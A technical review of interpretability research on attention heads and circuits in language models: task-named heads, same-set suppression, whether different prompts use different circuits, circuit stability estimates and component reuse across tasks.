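Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. A fairly small group of heads carried the answer to the end of the prompt. At the last token, a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, Haiku's answer changed. The query bias also matched this feature, which suggested that the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.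 Kamath and colleagues warned that their labels described only what the heads did on the prompts they studied.

Luger and colleagues examined the ordinary text on which one of these heads, the answer-selection head, was most active. None of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. That alone isn't surprising, since such questions are rare and a head is unlikely to handle only them. But the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing instead, and the head's PCA plots showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

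The attributions were more informative. In every example, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token, much as in induction. The QK circuit matched a feature marking some earlier content as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce content of that kind. One example was a function that classified the sentiment of a passage, and another was a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues describe the head as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity it is about to mention.

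The examples had the same structure but used entirely different features. For instance, the feature for answering a multiple-choice question was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head could have one broad job, or many separate jobs that happen to have the same form.

To decide between these, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the weight matrix that produces the head's keys, and looked for other features that ended up close to it. Even vectors at right angles can end up close. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. But if a head's keys use only the first number, both vectors become 1 and the head can't tell them apart.

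The features that the head's weights mapped closest to "correct answer" also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts than multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, these features were nearly at right angles to "correct answer". The same was true of the queries. When the researchers ran this analysis on a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features were about years, as one would expect if that head's jobs are separate.

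This is the best evidence that the answer-selection head is monosemantic (has one job), because it doesn't depend on which examples the researchers looked at. But keys have far fewer dimensions than residual-stream vectors, so any head will give some unrelated features similar keys. The argument therefore depends on the closest features sharing a meaning, and "relevant content" is vague enough to cover many features. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples, and they had no description of the head precise enough for an example to contradict.

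Cho and colleagues object to naming heads after tasks partly because the resulting list of separate types hides how the types are related. For example, such a list would separate the answer-selection head from induction heads, although both copy what they attend to and differ mainly in how they choose it.

Open models have heads that work in a similar way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) added passages arguing for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. In all four model families they tested, the passages worked mainly through a few heads in the middle layers that copy whichever option they attend to. The passages made these heads attend to the wrong option. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism when models had to choose the best of four web pages, but that task also asked for a letter from A to D, so the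 results don't show whether these heads do anything besides choose among labeled options.

### Same-set suppression

The fourth head, also from the middle layers, attends mostly between places, with some people and sports teams. The examples didn't fit the obvious guess that it connects things that belong together. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

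They tested this with 185 sentences that each said five cities were in a particular country, when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how it does this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, using short sentences that mentioned only that place, and subtracted the averages to leave what was specific to each one. These were the mean cosine similarities:

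| Comparison | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities start out somewhat similar, and the head's weights reverse the sign of that similarity. This lowers the scores of the cities that belong to the country. Because attention weights sum to one, more of the attention then goes to the foreign city, without the head having to detect that it is foreign. This is why Luger and colleagues call it same-set suppression.

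The rule worked much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples weren't about places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think the rule describes part of what the head does with places. Knowing the rule didn't make the examples clear to them, whereas with the line-width head they could recognize the three jobs in example after example once they knew what to look for.

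### Why "Ivory" attended to "a"

One example fit the rule better than it first seemed to. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This was puzzling because "a" does not suggest a place.

1. QK attribution showed that the pair contributing most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".
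2. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". The attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.
3. They tried the other 51 African countries. The median attention was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia.
4. To find out how a Zambian feature came to be at "a", they looked for an earlier head that attended from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with the country. They found one, and its OV circuit wrote the same Zambian features at "a".

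This is key composition, as in the induction circuit. The later head was responding to information about Zambia that was stored at "a", which a reader could not see from the words alone.

The swap is good evidence that belonging to the same country suppresses attention here too. It doesn't explain why Ivory Coast attracted about three times as much attention as the typical African country, although all of them are equally foreign to Zambia. It also doesn't explain why the Ivory Coast and Zambian features raised the score, when places that didn't belong together had almost no effect on average in the city test. The head also attended *from* the place that didn't fit, whereas in the constructed sentences it attended *to* that place. Luger and colleagues see the constructed sentences as one narrow case of a broader behavior that they haven't yet described.

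### From four heads to thousands

Four heads are too few to show how common each kind of misleading label is, and Luger and colleagues didn't choose them at random. They picked the line-width head, for example, because its jobs separated so cleanly. Researchers can now look at many more, because Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made the tool available for over 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. Visitors can search for heads that score highly on ready-made measures such as the induction score. But that score misses fuzzy induction, so these searches will mostly find heads that do what researchers already know how to measure.

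Attribution is also harder to run than the rest of the tool. Anthropic's *headvis*, the public version of the code, includes the display but only an outline of the programs behind it. Users have to complete the parts that compute attention patterns and PCA plots for their own model. QK and OV attribution also require a trained dictionary of features. Without one, users have only the patterns and plots, which would have revealed very little about the answer-selection head.

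Luger and colleagues would like a written description of each head that a person or another model could check against every example. The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues come close, because they predict a head's attention on new text, and those predictions can be shown to be wrong. However, the programs use only the words themselves. To predict that "Ivory" attends to "a", a program would also have to determine that an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at "a".

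## Do different prompts use different circuits? Two experiments that disagree

In the indirect-object task, swapping two names or repeating one of them changed which connections mattered, so a task may not have a single circuit. Two studies from June 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Wu and colleagues argue that differently worded prompts use different circuits, so a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that two circuits can look very different and still carry out the same computation.

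### Three ways a circuit can vary

Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variation:

- **Resampling variance:** the circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same source.
- **Rephrasing variance:** the circuit changes when they reword the prompts.
- **Sample-wise variance:** the faithfulness of a circuit differs from prompt to prompt.

They blame part of the resampling variance on how EAP-IG averages the slope of the performance measure: every step between the corrupted and clean inputs gets the same weight, even if the activation barely moves during some steps. Their replacement, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), weights each slope by how far the activation moves in that step:

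$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g_k$ is the slope at that point.

Their proof includes a case where the two methods disagree. An activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, and gets about 1.11. A second activation with a true effect of 1 scores 1 under both methods, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first activation higher. CEAP always ranks activations correctly if their effects are additive, but in a real transformer the effects often aren't.

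To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the CEAP circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more. The CEAP circuits weren't consistently more faithful, so CEAP mainly makes results easier to reproduce.

They worry less about sample-wise variance because the most extreme ratios come from prompts that the full model barely responds to. On one such prompt, a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Weak responses also tend to be spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the response.

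### Two groups of templates with almost no overlap

To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", followed different sentence patterns, and the model had to continue each with the right form of a verb. The circuits fell into two clear groups, overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges between groups.

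They report that circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. Some of this evidence is weaker. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits did not reach the faithfulness target even with about 20% of all edges. On Greater-Than, the templates differ only in the decade of the starting year, and most of their circuits don't form distinct groups.

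Wu and colleagues warn that changing a model's behavior through a known circuit could fail on an unfamiliar template. They also conclude that a complete task circuit may be unattainable, because nobody can test every wording. But that would be true only if new templates kept producing new circuits. Their agreement prompts covered many sentence patterns and fell into two groups. If other patterns also fell into these groups, two circuits could cover the whole task.

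The templates also require different computations, though both test subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb comes last, so its number is already available where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry the subject's number forward from the start of the sentence.

Wu and colleagues ran only one test of whether a circuit from one prompt works on another, using these two sentences. Their circuits had an overlap of 0.13. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

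| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

They interpret the negative score as a circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. But a circuit that did nothing would also produce a negative score, because everything outside the circuit still has its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. Their table doesn't include the score on the corrupted prompt, so we can't tell these explanations apart. The other transfer mostly worked, despite the low overlap.

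They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained to have very few nonzero weights, use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance. Making the sparse models even sparser increased this overlap, but it also increased the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the increase may only reflect that fewer components were available.

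### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed how common its words were. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next, so the task is a longer version of induction. They drew the words from four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

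At first, the circuits seemed to specialize by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). In models with more than 70 million parameters, the circuits for rare words were also larger and transferred better to other bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands had an accuracy of only 72% on the rarer ones.

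The next test was whether the edges found in only one condition were especially useful there. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one of them, and measured the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}.$$

Efficiency would be near 0% for specialized edges and 100% for edges that help equally on every condition. In the largest model, the unique edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 81%. When the researchers used mean ablation instead, efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%, but the edges also helped much less overall, and their advantage on their own condition was not statistically significant.

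The unique edges were also unstable, with only 1–2% appearing in all three extractions, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but their differences don't correspond to different computations.

Redundancy could explain why ACDC finds different edges for different sets of prompts. If two edges can carry the same information, ACDC may keep only one of them, and a tiny difference between the prompts can determine which. Keeping only the edges that appear in every circuit would therefore discard too much. In the largest model, those edges recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

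The important heads were more consistent than the edges. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the part shared by every condition. The unique edges more often involved heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. Edge overlap can therefore be low even when the main heads are the same.

### Keeping an edge or keeping the whole head

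Some ways of testing a circuit can also hide differences between edges. Suppose a head has 100 edges to later components, and the discovery method selects three of them. Edge-level evaluation leaves only those three intact and replaces the information sent along the other 97. Source-level evaluation leaves all 100 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level tests using only the edges common to all conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was 12% at the edge level and 85 percentage points higher at the source level, while the gap in the smallest model was 22 points. A source-level test shows that a set of heads is enough when every outgoing connection works, so it can't confirm that the circuit's own connections are the right ones. This matters because many explanations built from heads also include claims about which head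 sends information to which.

### Testing whether the difference is real

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models with interchange interventions. They took the residual-stream vector from the last position of one prompt, inserted it into the model's run on a prompt with words from another band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band.

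This evidence is weaker than it seems. The figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the vector contains a nearly finished answer, so the swap shows that the model stores its answers in the same form for common and rare words, but not that it computes them in the same way. The transfer tests are better evidence that the computation is the same.

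To check that the transfer test could detect specialization, the researchers built a positive control, a case where they knew the circuits should differ. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the models, ablating groups of components confirmed that copying depended on the later attention heads and the memorized answers on the later MLP blocks.

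In these models, circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large. Two sentence patterns might differ in only part of their mechanism, which would be harder to detect.

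### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Wu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Sentence pattern | Word frequency |
| Method | CEAP, one circuit per prompt | ACDC, one circuit per set of prompts |
| Overlap | Almost none between the two groups of agreement prompts | 0.37 to 0.76 between bands on copying |
| Transfer tests | One pair of prompts | Every pair of conditions |

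The results are compatible, because neither study ran the other's experiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, but they kept one sentence pattern and varied only the frequency of its nouns. Circuits from different frequency bands had overlaps of 0.54 to 0.84, and the transfer efficiency was at least 94%. So the choice of task alone doesn't explain the disagreement. It probably matters more that only the other team changed the sentence structure.

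Phantom specialization is a serious alternative explanation for the two groups of templates, since Wu and colleagues infer different mechanisms mainly from low overlap. But the case for it is weaker here than for word frequency, because the overlap between their groups is far lower than between any of the frequency bands. Random noise is also an unlikely cause, because overlap within each group is substantial. Redundancy could explain that pattern only if it favored the same edges on nearly every prompt in a group. The circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also often failed on other variants of their own task, which is some independent evidence that the differences between templates are real.

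A full transfer test on the sentence patterns would settle the disagreement. Researchers would extract several circuits from each pattern, run every circuit on every other pattern at the edge level, and include the scores on the corrupted prompts. They would also need to compare patterns where the deciding noun comes last with patterns where it comes earlier. ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so the test would need circuits that also specify positions. Otherwise, two patterns that use the same edge at different places in the sentence would look alike.

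If circuits from each group worked on the other group's prompts, the two groups would be another case of phantom specialization. If they worked only on their own group's prompts, the model would have at least two mechanisms for agreement. Testing the same circuits on new patterns would show whether the number of mechanisms keeps growing, which must be true for the pessimistic conclusion to hold.

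### Noise, or several right answers?

A circuit can also change because researchers estimated it badly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as a sampling problem, like an opinion poll. An edge has an exact effect on each prompt, but the circuit depends on the edge's average effect over all possible prompts, which researchers estimate from a sample.

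In GPT-2 small, they measured the effects exactly, with real patching. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. If an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it will help on most prompts. If the standard deviation is 0.12, the edge will appear to do harm on many prompts, and the circuit will depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

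Méloux and colleagues then repeated the discovery process on many versions of the data. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 under bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement, and 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased. On these averages, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, although Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues' two groups were clearest, so it doesn't directly contradict their results.

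Changing the settings of the discovery method had an even larger effect. On the indirect-object task in a small Llama model, one pair of settings gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.07. However, the circuits on that task had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about whether better circuits are stable.

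More data would reduce sampling noise, but it can't help if several circuits are equally correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found this problem, called non-identifiability, in tiny networks. Even a single circuit in these networks could have several valid interpretations, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues say their own results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since noise can also make circuits differ.

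Research on whole heads suggests that larger models have several sufficient circuits too. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. With the model's weights fixed, it adjusts all the gates together to make the right answers more likely. It then continues this process twice, once with a slight push toward 1 and once toward 0. A head helps with the task (facilitating) if its gate stays high both times, hinders it (interfering) if the gate stays low both times, and is irrelevant if the gate moves in the direction of the push.

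They repeated this with ten random seeds. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The table somewhat overstates the instability, because a head that helped in nine runs out of ten counts only in the last column. But even on mathematics, only a quarter of the heads helped in every run.

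They also compared two kinds of prompt on six word tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. One kind contained ten examples, and the other contained a written instruction and one example. For each task, they adjusted the gates using the other five to disable ten-example prompts while preserving instruction prompts, then tested that task. Accuracy with ten examples fell to zero, while accuracy with the instruction held up well on three of the six tasks. When they adjusted the gates to disable instruction prompts instead, accuracy with ten examples held up on four of the six.

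Disabling the heads harmed one version much more than the other, which is better evidence of a real difference between prompts than low overlap is. But the difference may lie in how the model works out what the prompt is asking for, and the same heads may produce the opposite word in both cases.

### A guarantee for small changes

If circuits change too easily with the data, one remedy is to keep only the parts that don't. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, randomly delete some of the prompts, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if it appears in more than a chosen share of the runs, $\tau$. They can then guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts, where

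$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and $p$ is the probability of deleting each prompt. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one prompt. Deleting 90% of the prompts instead would extend the guarantee to five, but the discovery method would have much less data to work with.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the indirect-object task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

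The guarantee doesn't cover a change of template, because rewording a task changes every prompt at once. It also doesn't show that the circuit is the only correct one. If two interchangeable edges each appear in half the runs, the method discards both, even though at least one is necessary for the task. Méloux and colleagues more modestly propose that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

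### Instability as a fact about the model

These remedies treat instability as a flaw in the explanation, but it could also reflect a flaw in the model. Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model with a general method for a task should use the same circuit throughout, while a model with a separate method for each kind of input will eventually meet an input that none of its methods can handle. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with a different algorithm for each template has failed to find the simplest solution.

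Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2 2B, using numbers with one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Sun kept a score for every edge, rather than selecting edges with a threshold, and compared how two combinations ranked them. When a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as a match, the combinations formed about five families. For example, problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number.

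Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, so a model with a general method should do equally well either way. But Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points when they were swapped. Sun also reports that asking a model to write out its reasoning can make its circuits more stable.

The number of families depends on the standard for a match. At 0.4, all 64 combinations belonged to one family, and near 1, almost every combination formed its own family, so a task may not have a single number of circuits. Sun didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another, so some families could be phantom specialization. The differences in accuracy are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on any method for finding circuits.

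## Circuits for six tasks in five models: consistent but not specific

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent across the examples of a task and specific to that task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a short passage (CopyColors), and an easy and a hard set of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

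For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit in the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with components (heads and whole MLP blocks) as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons.

They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which, like attribution patching, multiplies the change in a component's activation by a set of weights. Attribution patching takes these weights from the slope of the performance measure, while RelP gets them by dividing the model's output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back from the output, using fixed rules meant to keep the total constant. On 100 indirect-object prompts, RelP's estimates for the MLP outputs of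 GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

One of RelP's rules treats every head's attention weights as constants, so RelP gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. This is the main function of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit.

### Reuse@P, necessity and the specificity gap

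Let $C_i$ be the circuit for example $i$. The task circuit, $S_P$, contains every unit that appears in at least $P$% of these circuits. Reuse@P is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over all $n$ examples:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose a task has three examples, each with a circuit of ten components:

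| Example | Components in its circuit | Share in the task circuit at P = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H I J | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | A B C D E F G K L M | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | A B C D E F H N O R | 7 of 10 |

With three examples, a component has to appear in at least two circuits to reach 50%, so the task circuit consists of components A to H. Reuse@50 is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 73%. At $P$ = 100%, only A to F remain, and reuse falls to 60%.

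Necessity is how much more the model suffers from losing the task circuit than from losing a random set of other units, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}.$$

If the model gets 90% of questions right when intact, 72% without the random set, and 18% without the circuit, necessity is (72 − 18)/90, or 0.6.

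The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus its average loss without another task's circuit.

### Components and neurons give opposite results

These are the results with circuits of the top 10% of units and $P$ = 50%:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
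| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. With neuron circuits, removing the task's own did far more damage than removing another task's, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

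Consistency falls as the threshold gets stricter. For EAP-IG component circuits, mean reuse fell to 60.8% at $P$ = 85% and 38.5% at $P$ = 100%. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13 to 14 points; in the other three models it was close to zero.

Reuse can be high even when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, another open model, through training. Reuse was highest near the start, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still close to chance.

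The two methods' scores for the same components were weakly correlated (0.36). This helps explain why the circuits they find for the same task overlap less (0.23) than the circuits EAP-IG finds for two different tasks (0.56). One reason is that the methods favor different kinds of component, which affects what the study can show about heads.

### How much of this is about heads?

In the Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and each example's circuit has 24 components. If all 24 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 22 of them, so reuse and overlap will be high whatever the tasks. The circuits for logical expressions and for the indirect-object task were identical.

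The ablations are hard to interpret in these cases too. A model that loses 24 of its 26 MLP blocks will probably fail at almost anything, so removing one task's circuit can't do much more damage than removing another's. Too few MLP blocks are also left over to form a matching random set.

The Llama and Qwen models are more informative because heads made up 51–74% of their EAP-IG circuits, though this is still below heads' share of all components, about 96%. The components that two tasks shared were mostly MLP blocks, while heads tended to appear in only one of the two circuits. The heads might therefore be task-specific even though the whole circuits are not.

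Li and Subramani partly tested this by separately removing, for each pair of tasks, the shared components and the components unique to one task. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the unique components generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was again the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its unique components were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. This is some evidence against a hidden set of task-specific heads, but it isn't strong, because the unique sets could also contain MLP blocks and nobody ablated the heads alone.

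The neuron circuits can't fill this gap because they contain no attention heads. Comparing components with neurons therefore changes the kind of unit as well as its size. A fair test for attention would need smaller units inside heads, such as the single directions that Franco and colleagues traced.

### Three heads that six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads. Li and Subramani recorded where these heads attended from the last token on 16 prompts per task:

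- **Head 4.10** put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text.
- **Head 9.21** split its attention between that marker (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). On the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads did.
- **Head 15.18** put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, often on the words that mattered most. It put 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task.

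They conclude that the shared heads have general-purpose roles. This fits the attention patterns, but they did not examine what the heads write. Head 15.18 could be copying digits, truth values and names by one general rule, or doing something different with each.

### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder are a good compromise between components and neurons, but only in Gemma-2-2B. Mean Reuse@50 was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, while components scored at least 91% on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons, with a gap of 28% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. The feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

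A circuit that keeps only the features that recur across examples can miss the ones that determine the answer. In the indirect-object task, removing the circuit's 256 features left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

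### Reuse as a discovery

A model that solves many tasks with the same parts would be easier to understand than one with a separate mechanism for each, even though overlap between tasks has so far counted against circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for this kind of reuse in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the indirect-object task with Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the color of the pencil.

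The indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of 32 heads (78%). Both detect a repeated word and use it to direct mover heads, which work like the name movers in GPT-2 small. The indirect-object circuit also uses three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to steer away from the wrong name. The Colored Objects circuit instead has three heads that collect information about which object the question is about.

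GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colors, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head could help if they received the right signal, so they forced them to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The researchers had to know which colors were wrong, so this isn't a practical repair. But it is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between the circuits, because they used a finding from one task to correctly predict the effect of an intervention on another.

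Li and Subramani object that studies like this don't separate a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The objection is only partly right here, because Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two less similar tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit and 4 of the 16 in a circuit for naming capital cities also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. Heads that appear in every circuit can therefore explain only part of the high overlap between the two main tasks. However, larger models may not reuse particular heads in the same way. The two main tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the most important heads were still mover heads.

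*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) found that GPT-2 small uses some of the same heads to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 mattered for all three tasks, and removing any one of them from a circuit reduced performance by 28–73%. Head 4.4 connects neighboring members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, and head 9.1 promotes the next member. The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding that next member.

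They also ran each circuit alone on the other tasks. The scores below are percentages of the full model's logit difference between the next member and the last one shown:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The indirect-object circuit in the last row included all of the model's MLP blocks, so its failure must come from having the wrong heads. Tasks can share every MLP block and still depend on different heads. This doesn't contradict the low specificity gaps, because running a circuit alone tests whether its components are enough for another task, while ablating it tests whether they are necessary for that task.

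Lan and colleagues make a weaker argument about Llama-2-7B. Removing the 80 to 90 heads in a sequence circuit made the model fail on 92–100% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, compared with 20–33% when they removed 100 random heads. They infer that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But the removed circuit heads could also be heads needed for nearly every task, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing them on a task unrelated to numbers or sequences.

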